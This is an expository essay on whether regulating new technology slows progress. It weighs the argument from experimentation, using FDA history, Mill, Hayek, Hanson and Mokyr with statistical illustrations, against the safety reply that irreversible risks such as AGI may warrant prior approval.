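# Does Regulating Technology Slow Progress? The Argument from Experimentation and the Safety Reply

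## Kinds of regulation and the terms of the dispute

The argument from experimentation is an objection to regulating new technology. Its premise is that societies advance by trying many things and keeping what works. Rules that reduce the number and variety of trials would therefore slow progress, and the loss would grow over generations. People concerned with safety reply that people can learn from an error only if they survive it, and that a few technologies may leave nobody able to learn. Many of them apply this reply to artificial general intelligence (AGI), including many members of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to find out how to do the most good.

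In this dispute, "experiment" has a wide sense that includes a clinical trial, a new kind of shop, or an app that two students put online. *Variance* is the spread of outcomes across the different things people try. If twenty firms build a water pump to the same official drawing, the pumps will perform about alike. If each firm follows its own idea, several pumps will probably be worse than the official one, and one or two may be much better. *Selection* is the process by which people copy the successful trials and drop the failed ones. Buyers of a bad pump then lose some money for a while, but a good pump spreads, so higher variance can be beneficial even if the average trial is no better than before.

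*Irreversible harm* is damage that no later action can repair. Whether harm is irreversible can depend on the scale considered. A death is irreversible for the person who dies, but other people may learn from it and prevent similar deaths. An *existential risk* is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent loss of most of humanity's potential, and nobody could use the lessons of such a catastrophe to prevent another.

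AGI is AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people, and *superintelligence* is AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all of it. Nielsen (2024), in *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?*, emphasizes learning and defines AGI as AI that can rapidly learn to match an intelligent person at nearly any intellectual task. He adds that the definition implies nothing about how close today's systems are to AGI.

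### How rules bear on experiments

Regulation covers several quite different instruments, and they differ most in when they act.

| Kind | What it does | When it acts |
|---|---|---|
| Ban | Forbids an activity outright | Before any trial |
| Prior approval | Forbids an activity until a regulator has judged it safe | Before; the activity waits for the decision |
| Performance standard | Sets a result that every product must reach, such as a maximum braking distance, and leaves the method to the maker | Before sale, though no official need say yes to each product |
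| Disclosure duty | Obliges a firm to publish facts or report them to an authority | Before (a label, a notice of plans) or after (a report of side effects) |
| Liability | Makes whoever caused a harm pay for it | After, though the prospect of paying affects what firms try |
| Insurance | Spreads the cost of liability through premiums; some laws make it compulsory | Premiums come before the harm, compensation after |

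Bans and prior approval restrict experiments the most, because they can stop a technology before anyone has seen how it works in ordinary use. A performance standard excludes only designs that fail to meet it, but a standard written with existing technology in mind can also exclude a design that nobody had foreseen. Disclosure duties stop very little by themselves. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, placed such duties on developers of the largest AI models.

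Critics of regulation attack prior approval most often, and its standard example is the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). *Certified Safe* (2024), a proposal to extend prior approval to the most capable AI models, recounts how the system began. In 1937 S.E. Massengill sold a liquid form of sulfanilamide, a drug against strep infections, after testing it for flavour, appearance and fragrance. The liquid contained diethylene glycol, a poison, and more than 100 people died. A 1938 law required firms to submit evidence of safety before selling a new drug and gave the FDA 60 days to reject the drug. Amendments in 1962 extended the period to 180 days and required trials of effectiveness.

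Those amendments complicate the argument from experimentation a little. According to Global Health Now, a public-health news outlet, the demand for "adequate and well controlled" studies led to a sharp increase in clinical trials. Prior approval therefore blocks some experiments but also makes firms run others, including careful comparisons they might have had no commercial reason to run. An estimate of how such a rule affects the number of trials should include both effects.

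Regulators can also require approval at different stages. The FDA reviews trial results before deciding whether a drug may go on sale. *Certified Safe* proposes a much earlier approval requirement for AI. A developer would need authorization to begin training a model with more than some large amount of computation, so the regulator would be judging a system that does not yet exist. The developer would then need a certificate before deploying the model.

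Liability leaves the firm to decide what to try. If the firm must pay for whatever harm it causes, it has a reason to weigh that harm, and no official has to foresee it. Shavell (1983), in *Liability for Harm Versus Regulation of Safety*, identified four considerations that determine whether liability works better than direct regulation: whether the firm or the authority knows more about the risk, the chance that the firm could not pay for the harm in full, the chance that nobody would sue it, and administrative cost. The firm's ability to pay matters because a firm with assets of $10 million can lose at most $10 million, whether its accident costs the public $20 million or $1 billion. Liability therefore gives it no reason to take more care as the possible harm rises above $10 million.

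Liability costs less to enforce than regulation when accidents are rare. Shavell (2012) observes in *A Fundamental Enforcement Cost Advantage of the Negligence Rule over Regulation* that inspectors ordinarily check compliance with a regulation whether or not harm occurs, whereas courts consider negligence only after harm has occurred. Because liability applies only after harm, it is a poor instrument against existential risk, since it requires a solvent defendant, a surviving plaintiff and a working court. Insurance helps with harms of intermediate severity, because an insurer sets its premium in advance and can charge careless firms more, but it cannot compensate anyone for a catastrophe that the insurer does not survive.

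### The regulator's two errors

A regulator can err by approving a harmful new drug or by rejecting a beneficial one. Statisticians call these Type I and Type II errors. Delaying a beneficial drug is a mild form of the second error, since patients go without it until it is approved.

The FDA avoided the first error with thalidomide, a sleeping pill. By the agency's own account, its reviewer Frances Kelsey resisted constant pressure from the company and refused the application because the evidence was inadequate. About a year later, researchers in Germany and Australia linked the drug to severe birth defects, which turned out to affect thousands of babies. The drug never went on the US market. If Kelsey had approved it, newspapers could have printed photographs of the American children it harmed and named her as the official responsible.

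There are no such photographs of the second error's victims. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay*, a web page by critics of the agency, compares a child who dies of a drug's side effects with a child who dies of a disease that an unapproved drug would have cured. Reporters interview the first child's parents, and the manufacturer and the FDA get the blame. The second child's parents probably never learn that the drug exists. Even a doctor who suspects the truth can seldom say which patients would have lived, because the loss is the difference between the death rates with and without the drug, and only one of those rates occurs. Officials who care about their careers will therefore guard against the error that has visible victims. The page notes rare exceptions, above all AIDS, where well-organised patients publicised the harm caused by waiting.

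Its best anecdote comes from Henry Miller, who led the FDA team that reviewed genetically engineered human insulin in the early 1980s. The team was ready to recommend approval after four months, when the average review took more than two and a half years. Miller's supervisor agreed that the data were compelling but declined to sign, saying a quick approval would look bad if anything went wrong. This is the recollection of one insider who became a prominent critic. It makes the incentive believable but doesn't show how often that incentive decides a case. *Drug Evaluations*, an academic article, makes the same criticism of the whole system, arguing that US drug testing puts enormous weight on keeping out bad drugs and largely ignores the good ones it excludes.

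How strict the FDA should be can differ from disease to disease. In *Is the FDA Too Conservative or Too Aggressive?*, Montazerhodjat and Lo used US data on the burden of each disease to find the standard of proof that would minimise the expected harm from approving ineffective drugs and rejecting effective ones. The usual standard tolerates a 2.5% chance of approving a drug that does not work. They found this far too strict for pancreatic cancer, which is deadly and for which they assumed no existing therapy; the best figure there was 27.9%. They found it too lax for prostate cancer, which kills more slowly and less often.

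The critics also argue on their web page that allowing a bad drug is an error that tends to correct itself, through complaints, lawsuits and medical review, while a wrongful refusal can last for years without pressure on anyone to reverse it. This seems broadly right for most drugs, although the correction only stops sales and does not undo earlier harm. In 1937 the FDA needed nearly all its inspectors and chemists to recover the remaining sulfanilamide, which had already killed people. The claim also assumes that the harm appears soon, that someone can trace it to its cause, and that it stays small relative to the society that has to correct it. If a technology fails those conditions, the asymmetry reverses, because changing the rule can still end a wrongful refusal but cannot correct a wrongful permission.

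### Permissionless innovation and the precautionary principle

Officials usually have to decide before they know which error they will make, so much of the dispute is about the default. Thierer (2014), in *Permissionless Innovation*, calls this "the permission question": whether the makers of a new technology must get approval from public officials before they develop and release it.

*Permissionless innovation* is the policy of allowing new technology by default and dealing with harms as they appear. Adam Thierer could not find the first user of the phrase when he wrote the Technology Liberation Front's *Does Permissionless Innovation Even Mean Anything* (2017), but Manne (2014), in *Permissionless innovation does not mean "no contracts required"*, reports hearing that the internet pioneer Vint Cerf coined it with private gatekeepers in mind. Thierer notes that the policy's defenders rarely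 call for the abolition of any law or agency, and that many of them mean little more than "don't rush to regulate". He does insist that the burden of proof falls on those who want to restrict a technology, who must bring evidence of concrete harm. Where intervention is necessary, he almost always prefers a response after the fact.

The *precautionary principle* is the policy of restricting an activity that may cause grave harm before anyone has proven that it does. In *The precautionary principle*, a research paper for the European Parliament, Bourguignon (2015) traces it to the *Vorsorgeprinzip*, or foresight principle, of German air-pollution law in the 1970s. Its best-known wording is in the 1992 *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development*, in which governments agreed that where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage", a lack of full scientific certainty is no reason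 to put off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation.

That wording is fairly modest, and much of the dispute over precaution comes from the gap between it and stronger versions. Bourguignon distinguishes three readings. On the minimal reading, uncertainty does not excuse inaction. On the median reading, it justifies action even before anyone has fully established cause and effect. On the maximal reading, it makes regulation necessary until someone has proven that there is no danger. Thierer adopts the maximal reading when he describes the principle as requiring developers to prove first that they will cause no harm of any kind. But most experts, according to Bourguignon, think the principle requires neither bans nor a reversed burden of proof. Cranfield University's *An empirical study of the use of the precautionary principle* found that EU legislation invoking the principle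 also varied, from codes of practice to outright product bans.

The two defaults are closer once their exceptions are considered. Thierer's no longer applies when someone makes a compelling case that an invention will seriously harm society. An essay in Communications of the ACM, a computing magazine, argues for permissionless innovation as the general policy for AI but accepts that "existential threats" may need control. The Rio text, which takes the precautionary side, calls only for cost-effective measures. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* presents a formal model in which the weak form of precaution is compatible with a weak duty to protect innovation.

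The two sides still disagree about what to do while the evidence is coming in. The OECD, citing the economists Gollier and Treich, describes prevention as managing a risk and precaution as managing the wait for better information. Waiting has *option value*, the value of keeping a choice open until more is known. Thierer would answer that much of the information comes only from use, so a society that waits may learn very little. Goldfus, in an essay also titled *Permissionless Innovation*, objects that a technology's effects take time to show and that new technologies now arrive faster than regulators can write rules, so a promise to deal with problems later is worth less than it was. Both sides' burdens of proof are hard to meet for a technology with no track record, because nobody can show that a system that does not yet exist is safe or that it does concrete harm.

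### Three claims and four questions

Opponents of regulation often slide between three claims that need different evidence.

The first is that regulation has costs, which hardly anyone denies. *Certified Safe*, which argues for prior approval, lists keeping regulatory overhead low as one of five major challenges for its own scheme.

A much stronger claim is that regulation is now excessive, meaning that loosening present rules would do more good than harm. Anyone who makes this claim has to compare the two errors separately for each field, because rules can be too strict for pancreatic cancer drugs without being too strict for pesticides or airliners.

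Neither of these claims implies that regulating AGI would be a mistake. A person can believe that the FDA causes many deaths and still want to require prior approval for AGI, because a bad drug harms only the people exposed to it, while a superintelligence might harm everyone. A person can also be content with existing regulation but oppose rules for AGI, for instance because they fear *regulatory capture*, in which firms steer the agency that regulates them, usually against new competitors. A person's general attitude to technology does not determine their view on AGI either. Nielsen has spent his career in science and considers an existential catastrophe from superintelligence all too plausible.

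The positions part on four questions:

1. What has regulation cost in innovation that never happened, and how much of that cost bought safety in return?
2. Can people correct the harm that AI does after it has happened, as they have usually managed with drugs and machines, or might the first serious failure be the last?
3. How should one weigh the benefits lost to delay, which are likely but limited, against a catastrophe that may be improbable and would be permanent?
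4. Can rules reduce the chance of such a catastrophe and leave most experiments alone, or does any rule strong enough for the one purpose defeat the other?

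## The argument that regulation reduces variation and slows progress

The argument from experimentation starts from the premise that nobody can tell in advance which new ideas will work, so people do best by trying many of them. Selection then spreads the best result to most people, so progress depends much more on how good the best trial is than on how good the average one is.

The microscope shows how hard it can be to predict an invention's benefits. Early microscopes blurred the image and distorted its colours until Joseph Jackson Lister solved the problem with a new lens in 1830. In his Nobel lecture in economics, *The Past and Future of Innovation*, Mokyr (2025) describes how this let scientists see bacteria clearly and led to arguably the most beneficial discovery in history. An official ranking projects in 1830 by their likely benefit to health would probably not have put lens-making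 near the top.

John Stuart Mill gave an early version of the argument in *On Liberty* (1859). He wanted society to allow "different experiments of living", as long as they did not injure others, because practice would show which ways of life were worth adopting. He thought that only a few people's experiments would improve on established practice if others adopted them, but that human life would stagnate without those few people. The freedom to experiment can therefore be valuable even if most experiments are worthless.

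Mill's argument is a strong case against uniformity but not a general objection to safety rules. He was writing mainly about how individuals live, and he treated trade separately. Because selling goods affects other people, he thought society could in principle regulate it, and he accepted warning labels on poisons and a register of buyers. He also thought the state should collect the results of many experiments and pass them on, "instead of tolerating no experiments but its own".

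The economist Friedrich Hayek argued in *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960) that people need liberty largely because nobody knows who will make the next useful discovery or which freedom that person will need. A freedom that one person in a million uses may therefore benefit the rest more than a freedom that everyone uses. Prior approval fits badly with this view, because an official can judge a proposal only by what people already know. Hayek accepted general rules on health and safety, but held that people almost always underestimate their disadvantages because nobody can fully count the developments that such rules prevent.

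Critics today reason in much the same way about AI. Dean Ball, who helped write the Trump administration's AI Action Plan, told the interviewer Robert Wiblin that too little is known yet, and that adopting the wrong rules too early could lock society into a poor political and economic order. The law article *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) presents legal restraint as a way to let the law evolve along with technology. Bryan and Teodoridis (2024), in *Balancing market innovation incentives and regulation in AI*, add that markets usually reward innovation too little, so overly strong rules worsen an existing shortage of innovation. An inventor bears the whole cost of a failed trial but must share the gains from a successful one with imitators.

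### The expected best of many trials

A calculation illustrates how much the number of trials can matter, though it does not estimate the effect of any actual rule. Suppose the trials are independent and their results come from the same distribution. If F(x) is the chance that one result falls below x, then the chance that all n results fall below x is F(x)^n. These probabilities determine the expected best result.

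If results follow a normal distribution (a bell curve), the expected best of 100 trials is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean, and the expected best of 10 is 1.54. Cutting the trials from 100 to 10 therefore lowers the expected best result by about one standard deviation, which is a real loss but hardly a catastrophic one.

The loss is much larger when a few results are far better than the rest. In a Pareto distribution with minimum 1 and exponent 2, for example, the chance that a trial's result exceeds x is 1/x², so one trial in four exceeds 2 and one in a hundred exceeds 10. The average result is 2, but the expected best of 100 trials is about 17.7 and the expected best of 10 is about 5.7. Cutting the number of trials from 100 to 10 therefore reduces the expected best result by about two-thirds. Rare, enormous successes raise these expected values, and the median best of 100 is only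 about 12.

Returns on invention look more like the second case. Scherer and Harhoff reported in *Technology Policy for a World of Skew-Distributed Outcomes* (2000) that the top tenth of innovations in their samples earned between 48% and 93% of total returns, compared with about 32% in the Pareto illustration. These figures cover only what owners earned, and the benefits to everyone else may be distributed differently.

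The effect of a rule depends on which trials it removes:

| What a rule does to 100 trials | Expected best, normal (standard deviations above the mean) | Expected best, Pareto |
|---|---|---|
| Removes none | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| Removes 5 at random | 2.49 | 17.3 |
| Removes 50 at random | 2.25 | 12.6 |
| Removes 90 at random | 1.54 | 5.7 |
| Removes the worst 90 | 2.51 | 17.7 |
| Removes only the best one | 2.15 | 8.9 |

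Screening out only bad trials does not lower the best result, however many are removed. If the screen ignores how promising trials are, it lowers the best result substantially only when it removes a large share of them. By far the most harmful mistake is to stop the best trial, which in the Pareto case lowers the best result about as much as losing 75 trials at random.

Safety regulators try to screen for danger, and how much this slows progress depends on whether the dangerous ideas are also the promising ones. A rule that stops the five most dangerous trials in a hundred will barely slow progress if danger and promise are unrelated, but it may stop the best trial if the most powerful ideas are also the most dangerous. Hayek's premise of ignorance is of limited help here because it implies only that officials cannot pick the winners. They may still be able to recognise some of the dangers,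 such as a poison in a medicine.

Rules can also make trials more alike without reducing their number. If 100 firms must all use a similar method and the spread of their results halves, the expected best falls to 1.25 standard deviations, which is less than ten unrestricted firms would achieve. This is a good reason to prefer performance standards to rules that prescribe a method. But a rule may also improve the average trial by making people take more care. A rule that halved the number of trials but raised the average by half a standard deviation would bring the expected best to 2.75, slightly above the unregulated figure.

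These figures leave out the losses from failed trials. The value of experimentation is the benefit of the best trial to everyone who copies it, minus the losses from all the others. The argument is therefore strongest where trials are cheap, failures are small and copying is easy, and it fails for a trial that could end civilization.

### Slow governments and fast markets

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, applies the same reasoning to institutions. In *Why Excess Regulation?* (2026), he describes a world of many evolving systems that influence one another, including species, nations, firms, cultures and charities. They differ in what he calls adaption power, which is how fast a system can search for and adopt better-adapted alternatives. Markets have a lot of it because many firms try different things and the unsuccessful ones close. Governments have little because a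 country usually has only one drug regulator at a time, for example, and a bad rule can last for decades with no rival rule to displace it.

Hanson argues that if these systems influenced each other equally, the fast ones would tend to restrain and direct the slow ones, and the whole would adapt well. In practice, governments influence markets much more than markets influence governments. When firms try to shape government, people often condemn it as corruption or conspiracy. The slow system therefore directs the fast one, and Hanson thinks this generally makes the whole adapt less well.

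He then asks whether government might be an exception, and answers with history. Large-scale coordination helped win wars, which gave an advantage to empires that could tax and draft from smaller communities and resist interference from them. Law reduced destructive conflict, and it worked better when the parties to a dispute had little influence over the court. Later, rulers found that a shared national culture increased support for their wars. People who felt they belonged to one national community then began to use government to regulate each other's behaviour, much as members of a forager band meddle in each other's affairs. On this account, central governments became powerful because power helped them win wars and settle disputes, and excess regulation was a side effect.

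This is a plausible account of where the power to regulate came from, but it does not show that present regulation is excessive. Hanson says that most specific regulations seem to him worse than the private arrangements that would probably arise without them, but he offers no measurements.

Speed of adaptation is also only part of what matters, because a fast system adapts to whatever rewards it. A firm that saves money by dumping waste in a river is adapting quickly to prices that leave out the harm to people downstream. One reader made a similar objection in a comment on the essay, arguing that regulation exists to curb such harm and cannot do so if the market can control the regulator. Hanson's general rule would also seem to count regulatory capture as a partial remedy, because the fast system is steering the slow one, although many critics of regulation consider capture one of its worst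 faults.

Hanson objects to slow and incompetent government but does not oppose government on principle. In *Dangers of Competent Governance* he writes that he favours less government because he thinks coordination problems are milder, and governing mechanisms weaker, than other people do. He invented futarchy, a system in which betting markets would help choose policies, and he admits that its success would lead to much more government, which also worries him. Weak government may be a major reason past societies had so much competition, and a very competent government could manage without that competition. If a society directed such a government towards bad ends, it would decline faster than before.

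### When every country adopts the same rule

A bad rule does limited harm if other countries have different ones. If one government bans a technology and another allows it, the first can watch the results and reconsider. Hanson thinks that this selection among rules has largely stopped. *The World Forager Elite*, which he wrote during the first year of the Covid-19 pandemic, starts with the puzzle of why hostile American rules seem to have killed some technologies everywhere, when dozens of nations compete and a technology that one rejects should attract the others.

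Hanson says the United States gave up a workable system of property rights in radio spectrum for government control, and nearly every other country copied it for decades. He adds that most countries also followed American rules on aircraft. Many people expected China to defy the consensus against human cloning, but he notes that it did not. In his account of the pandemic, health authorities around the world first planned to treat the virus like earlier ones, then switched to lockdowns and masks at nearly the same time. He complains that they rejected even small trials of the alternatives.

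Hanson attributes this pattern to regulators' incentives. People blame a regulator far more for a failure if its policy differed from everyone else's. Elites in different countries talk to each other and form a consensus, and authorities defer to it. When only a few countries can pursue a technology at first, they also set the initial standards, and cautious regulators elsewhere hesitate to depart from them. As a result, he says, policy has varied much more over time than between places, and policy experimentation is "far below optimum".

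Suppose that 100 countries choose their rules independently, with normally distributed results. As in the earlier illustration, the expected best result is 2.51 standard deviations above the mean. If regulators copy each other so closely that the results have a correlation of 0.9, the expected best result falls to 0.79 standard deviations above the mean, which is slightly lower than it would be for three countries that chose independently.

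Hanson rejects another explanation, that regulators converge because they have all found the best policy. He argues that the usual policies often look wrong to him in detail, and that the pandemic policies changed all at once without strong new evidence. The second reason is better, because the first depends on his own judgement of each policy. One of his readers proposed that rules converge on best practice as industries learn from accidents, and gave aviation as an example.

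Convergence is also far from complete. Sweden avoided a general lockdown in 2020. British researchers deliberately infected volunteers with the coronavirus in 2021, the kind of trial Hanson had said was being rejected everywhere. American farmers widely grow genetically modified crops, while most EU countries grow none. Hanson's claim probably describes a tendency that is strong in some fields and weak in others.

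### Europe's many jurisdictions

The history of Europe provides the best-known evidence that variation between countries helps progress. Mill attributed the continent's advance to its diversity of character and culture. The economic historian Joel Mokyr has worked out how this could have happened. In *The Market for Ideas and the Great Enrichment* (2017), he asks why the modern rise in living standards began in Europe, whose craftsmen in 1500 were not obviously more skilled than those of India or China.

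Part of his answer is that conservatives in Europe could not coordinate. The Jesuits wanted to suppress Copernican astronomy and infinitesimal mathematics, but they could not do so north of the Alps. Authors avoided the censors by publishing abroad, and scholars in trouble moved to other states, where they often received a warm welcome and a pension. Rulers also competed for talent. In 1666 the kings of France and Poland both offered positions to the Florentine mathematician Vincenzo Viviani, and the Grand Duke of Tuscany had to make a counteroffer to keep him.

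Political fragmentation gave Europe variation, but Europe also needed a way to select the better ideas. Mokyr argues that the Republic of Letters provided it. This was a single network of scholars across the continent's many states who evaluated each other's work and gave credit to whoever published a discovery first. For example, chemists had thought that burning released a substance called phlogiston, but they abandoned the theory after Lavoisier's experiments showed that it was wrong. If scholars had kept their discoveries within their own borders, Europe would still have had plenty of variety, but countries would have copied little from each other.

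Fragmentation also led to destructive wars. The French religious wars and the Thirty Years War devastated many prosperous regions, and soldiers spread disease. In his Nobel lecture, Mokyr counts only 60 to 70 years between 1500 and 2000 in which Europe had no major conflict. He still thinks that competition between nations has been good for science and technology, but he calls it a "knife-edge problem" and cites August 1914 as an example of where such competition can lead.

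The European case supports freedom of thought more directly than freedom from safety rules. The scholars were escaping censorship, and a ban on teaching Copernicus did not protect anyone from injury. Europe is also just one case, and some historians attribute much more of its growth to conquest and slavery. Mokyr replies that superior technology made European colonialism possible, so the technology still needs an explanation.

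Mokyr and Hanson agree that institutions adapt more slowly than technology, but they draw different conclusions. Hanson wants slow institutions to have less control over fast ones. Mokyr points out that a population can evolve to suit a changing environment, but that mass extinction may follow if the change comes too fast. For this reason, he worries about the acceleration of technological change. He also thinks innovation needs a government that is neither too controlling nor too absent.

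### Decay and the fear of a world state

A single world government would end variation between countries. In *Will World Government Rot?*, written before *Why Excess Regulation?*, Hanson asks what would happen to such a government over time. He grants that global governance can prevent wars, widen trade and deal with problems like climate change. Earlier writers had identified drawbacks such as internal conflict and the danger of a totalitarian regime that nobody could remove, and Hanson adds another, which he calls rot.

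Some systems, such as organisms and large software, decay with age. Each change to a large program makes its parts depend on each other more, which makes the next change harder, and programmers usually replace the program eventually. Legal systems also grow more complex and harder to change, and older firms grow more slowly than young ones. Other systems, such as the biosphere and industries with many competing firms, seem to keep improving. However, innovation drops when a few firms dominate an industry or when intrusive rules apply to it worldwide.

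Hanson does not know which features separate systems that decay from those that improve, and he wonders whether keeping global institutions simple and modular would be enough to prevent decay. His examples suggest that replacement could explain the difference. An industry can improve while its individual firms decay, because new firms replace the old ones. A world government would have no rival to replace it, so nothing outside it would correct its decline.

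In *Peter Thiel Recognizes the Antichrist*, Cannon (2025) summarises an interview in which Peter Thiel, the investor who co-founded PayPal, said that technology and culture had stagnated for decades, with digital technology as the main exception. Thiel blamed anxiety about growth, which he said had increased risk aversion and regulatory barriers since the 1970s. He warned that a growing fear of existential risk could lead to totalitarian rule over the world in the name of safety.

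The argument makes a political claim that, because a restriction in one country does not bind the others, people who fear AI, pandemics or nuclear war tend to look for worldwide control. *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist*, a sympathetic post, quotes Thiel as calling one-world governance the default political solution to all these risks. Someone who wanted to rule the world could therefore, in his words, "talk about Armageddon nonstop". Thiel calls this figure the Antichrist, after biblical prophecy, but the argument does not depend on the theology. The New World's *Peter Thiel and the Antichrist* quotes a passage from the same interview in which he asks only that people who discuss existential risks include this one. He takes the other dangers seriously too, and *Part II*, a Hoover Institution interview with him, discusses both the fear of Armageddon and the danger of a single world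 government.

*EA as Antichrist*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, sets out Thiel's reasoning. In this argument, stagnation leads to conflict because people compete over a limited pool of resources, and AI seems to be the only source of technological growth in the near future. The threat from AI is not that large, because AI will not be that transformative, so society should accept more risk from new technology in return for growth. The conclusion depends heavily on the premise about the size of the threat, which safety advocates reject.

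Fear of nuclear war is the closest historical test of Thiel's prediction. AI Impacts' *Muddling Along Is More Likely Than Dystopia* imagines someone in 1978 who expects a nuclear war, a police state or a world authority that is set up to control nuclear weapons and gets out of hand. None of these happened, but American regulators tightened the rules until new nuclear power plants became uneconomical, which seems to have affected research worldwide. This is only one case, but it looks more like Hanson's unplanned convergence than Thiel's world state.

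### Hidden failures and lucky successes

Much of the historical case for free experimentation relies on famous successes, which are a biased sample. Jerker Denrell, who studies how organisations learn, argues in *Vicarious Learning, Undersampling of Failure, and the Myths of Management* (2003) that people learn from the firms they can observe, which are mostly survivors. Risky practices can then appear to improve performance even if they do not, because many of the firms that tried them and failed have disappeared.

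Suppose that 100 bold firms each have a one-in-ten chance of multiplying their money by five and otherwise go bankrupt, while 100 cautious firms each earn 5%. On average, ten bold firms survive. Someone who studies only the survivors will find that bold firms earned 400% and cautious firms 5%, although the bold firms together lost half their money. Histories of technology have the same bias, giving far more space to vaccines and aeroplanes than to the radioactive tonics people drank in the 1920s.

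This objection weakens the evidence but does not refute the arithmetic of the best trial. If everyone can copy what the ten successful firms discovered, society may gain even though the founders as a group lost money. But the record of successes cannot show how many failures each one required or who paid for them. Critics of regulation can point out that evidence is also missing for inventions that a rule prevented, since they leave no record either.

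Selection can also go wrong when people copy trials that succeeded by luck. If the visible result of a trial has a correlation of 0.6 with its real quality, the trial that looks best out of 100 has an expected quality 1.50 standard deviations above the mean, compared with 2.51 if results matched quality perfectly. Picking the best of only ten trials would do about as well if their quality could be seen perfectly. A rule that improves the evidence can therefore make up for some of the trials it prevents, and the requirement that drug firms run controlled studies may be an example. Hanson also treats variation as insufficient without selection, and he titled a September 2026 post on his blog, *Overcoming Bias*, "Innovation Without Feedback Is Drift".

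### Ordinary skill and the cost of diversity

The premise that only the best trial matters is also too simple, because the average matters as well, at least for the skills people need to copy a success. Leonardo da Vinci's designs never became working machines, largely because the necessary materials and workmanship did not exist. Mokyr distinguishes three groups behind the Industrial Revolution: inventors who made major breakthroughs, "tweakers" who improved and adapted inventions, and skilled workers who built and maintained the machines. A society with brilliant inventors and poor craftsmen would have gained little from its best ideas.

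Small improvements can also add up without any outstanding trial. The real price of watches fell by an average of 1.3% a year between 1685 and 1810, or about four-fifths in total. After the invention of the spiral-spring balance in the seventeenth century, no single major invention accounted for the decline. Watchmakers divided their work more finely and learned by doing. Each improvement was still a kind of trial that others could copy, so this history also supports experimentation, though of a modest and cheap sort. A rule that prescribed how to make a watch could have stopped these improvements, while one that applied only to rare and very large projects would not have affected them.

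*Paradox of Diversity in the Collective Brain* (Schimmelpfennig et al., 2022) describes how people who differ in their knowledge and habits have more ideas to combine but find it harder to communicate and work together. British railways had a similar problem with incompatible track. In the 1840s some lines used a wide gauge and others a narrow one, so workers at Gloucester had to move freight by hand from one train to another. In 1846 Parliament made the narrower gauge the standard for most new lines. The rule ended a useful experiment but let trains run from one line to the next.

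Hanson acknowledges this drawback. *Will World Government Rot?* lists wider standards as a benefit of large-scale government and diversity as an obstacle to coordination. Variation is therefore likely to be most useful while people are still finding out what works. It becomes less useful once they need their machines, contracts or laws to fit together.

### Cultural drift and the meaning of "adaptive"

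Hanson's broadest claim is that humanity's culture may be losing its ability to adapt. In *Our Big Oops* he argues that cultural evolution needs enough variety and selection to keep up with environmental change and random drift. Three hundred years ago there were hundreds of thousands of largely independent peasant cultures. The environment changed slowly, and when one culture went wrong, war, famine or disease soon removed it and its neighbours took its place. Since then these cultures have merged into a few hundred national ones, and then into a single dominant culture of the world's elites. Cultures now rarely die out, while the world economy doubles in less than twenty years.

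Norms that individuals cannot easily change on their own may therefore have been drifting in harmful directions. Hanson's main example is low fertility, and he also lists excessive regulation of commerce. If present trends continue, he expects the world's population and economy to peak and decline over the coming centuries, and innovation to stop. He has called this projection naive, but considers it more likely than any other specific scenario.

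In the same essay, Hanson concedes that the problem does not affect behaviour that is easy to vary individually, and that innovation in technology and business practices is running at record rates. This is consistent with his view that regulation slows progress, because the rates might have been higher still, and even a small difference compounds over generations. But it means that the claim that technology has already slowed needs evidence from particular industries, since the general decline in cultural variety does not support it.

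Hanson uses "adaptive" in the standard biological sense, in which a practice is adaptive if it helps the people who follow it leave descendants whose line continues. Such a practice need not make anyone's life better. The pressures that kept the old peasant cultures adaptive were largely hunger, violence and disease, and Hanson notes that bringing these back might help, at "obviously severe costs". He also suspects that wealth has been returning people to the habits of foragers, with more leisure and democracy and less war and dominance. Most people would call several of those changes improvements. A law against child labour could likewise be good even if it led families to have fewer children and was therefore maladaptive in this sense.

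Hanson answers the objection that people need not care whether their behaviour is adaptive. He writes that maladaptive lineages disappear, so anyone who wants to achieve something through their long-term lineage needs it to survive. He also considers splitting the world into many insular groups, which would restore variety, but he thinks this would be hard to enforce and would greatly harm innovation.

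His answer shows that a society must survive to achieve other things, but not that it should adopt whatever practices would make it spread fastest. People who care about more than their own lineage may reasonably give up some growth for other goods. How much growth a society could give up without endangering its survival is an empirical question, and Hanson's essay does not estimate the amount.

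## Why critics distrust AI regulation in practice

Hanson's argument about adaptation would apply even if able and honest officials wrote the rules. Many opponents of AI regulation instead distrust the officials, and expect a real agency to misjudge the technology, keep bad rules for decades and come to serve the firms it should restrain. People who fear AI can share these doubts, and some critics conclude that regulation would make a catastrophe more likely.

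### Unforeseen consequences

The economist John Cochrane, of Stanford's Hoover Institution, argues that regulators cannot write good rules about effects that nobody can foresee, which economists call the knowledge problem. In a 2024 essay, quoted at length in Sooran's *Cochrane's Law*, he claims that nobody ever foresaw the social and political effects of inventions from movable type to social media. Scholars still disagree about whether the Industrial Revolution helped or hindered democracy. Managerial Econ's *Fabulous essay on the history of trying to regulate technology* (2024) includes a passage on printing, which arguably led to the Reformation and a century of war. The Church censored what it saw as misinformation, but nobody at the time knew what the political consequences would be.

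In the conclusion of his essay, reprinted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *AI, Society, and Democracy*, Cochrane responds to his fellow economist Daron Acemoglu, who wrote that disrupting a complex society has unforeseen consequences, so people should pay more attention to where innovation is heading. Cochrane agrees that the consequences are unforeseeable, but concludes that regulators therefore cannot manage them in advance. He wants governments to wait for experience before regulating, as they did with aircraft. He doubts that a safety regulator in 1910 could have written the rules for a Boeing 737 without killing air travel.

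This is a good argument against rules that depend on predicting what AI will do to jobs or democracy. It is weaker against rules about a specific danger, because officials did not need to predict how aviation would change society to see that aeroplanes could crash. It also undermines optimistic forecasts, including Cochrane's own closing prediction that "It's going to be great."

One of his examples counts against waiting to regulate. He thinks the Covid-19 pandemic almost certainly came from an engineered virus, and that gain-of-function research, which can make viruses more dangerous, was what really needed regulating. The origin of the virus remains disputed, but if he is right, a rule was needed before the pandemic, and the experience to guide it came only after millions of people had died. The knowledge problem is mainly a reason to delay regulation, and it hardly applies to disclosure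 duties, which would give officials some of the knowledge they lack.

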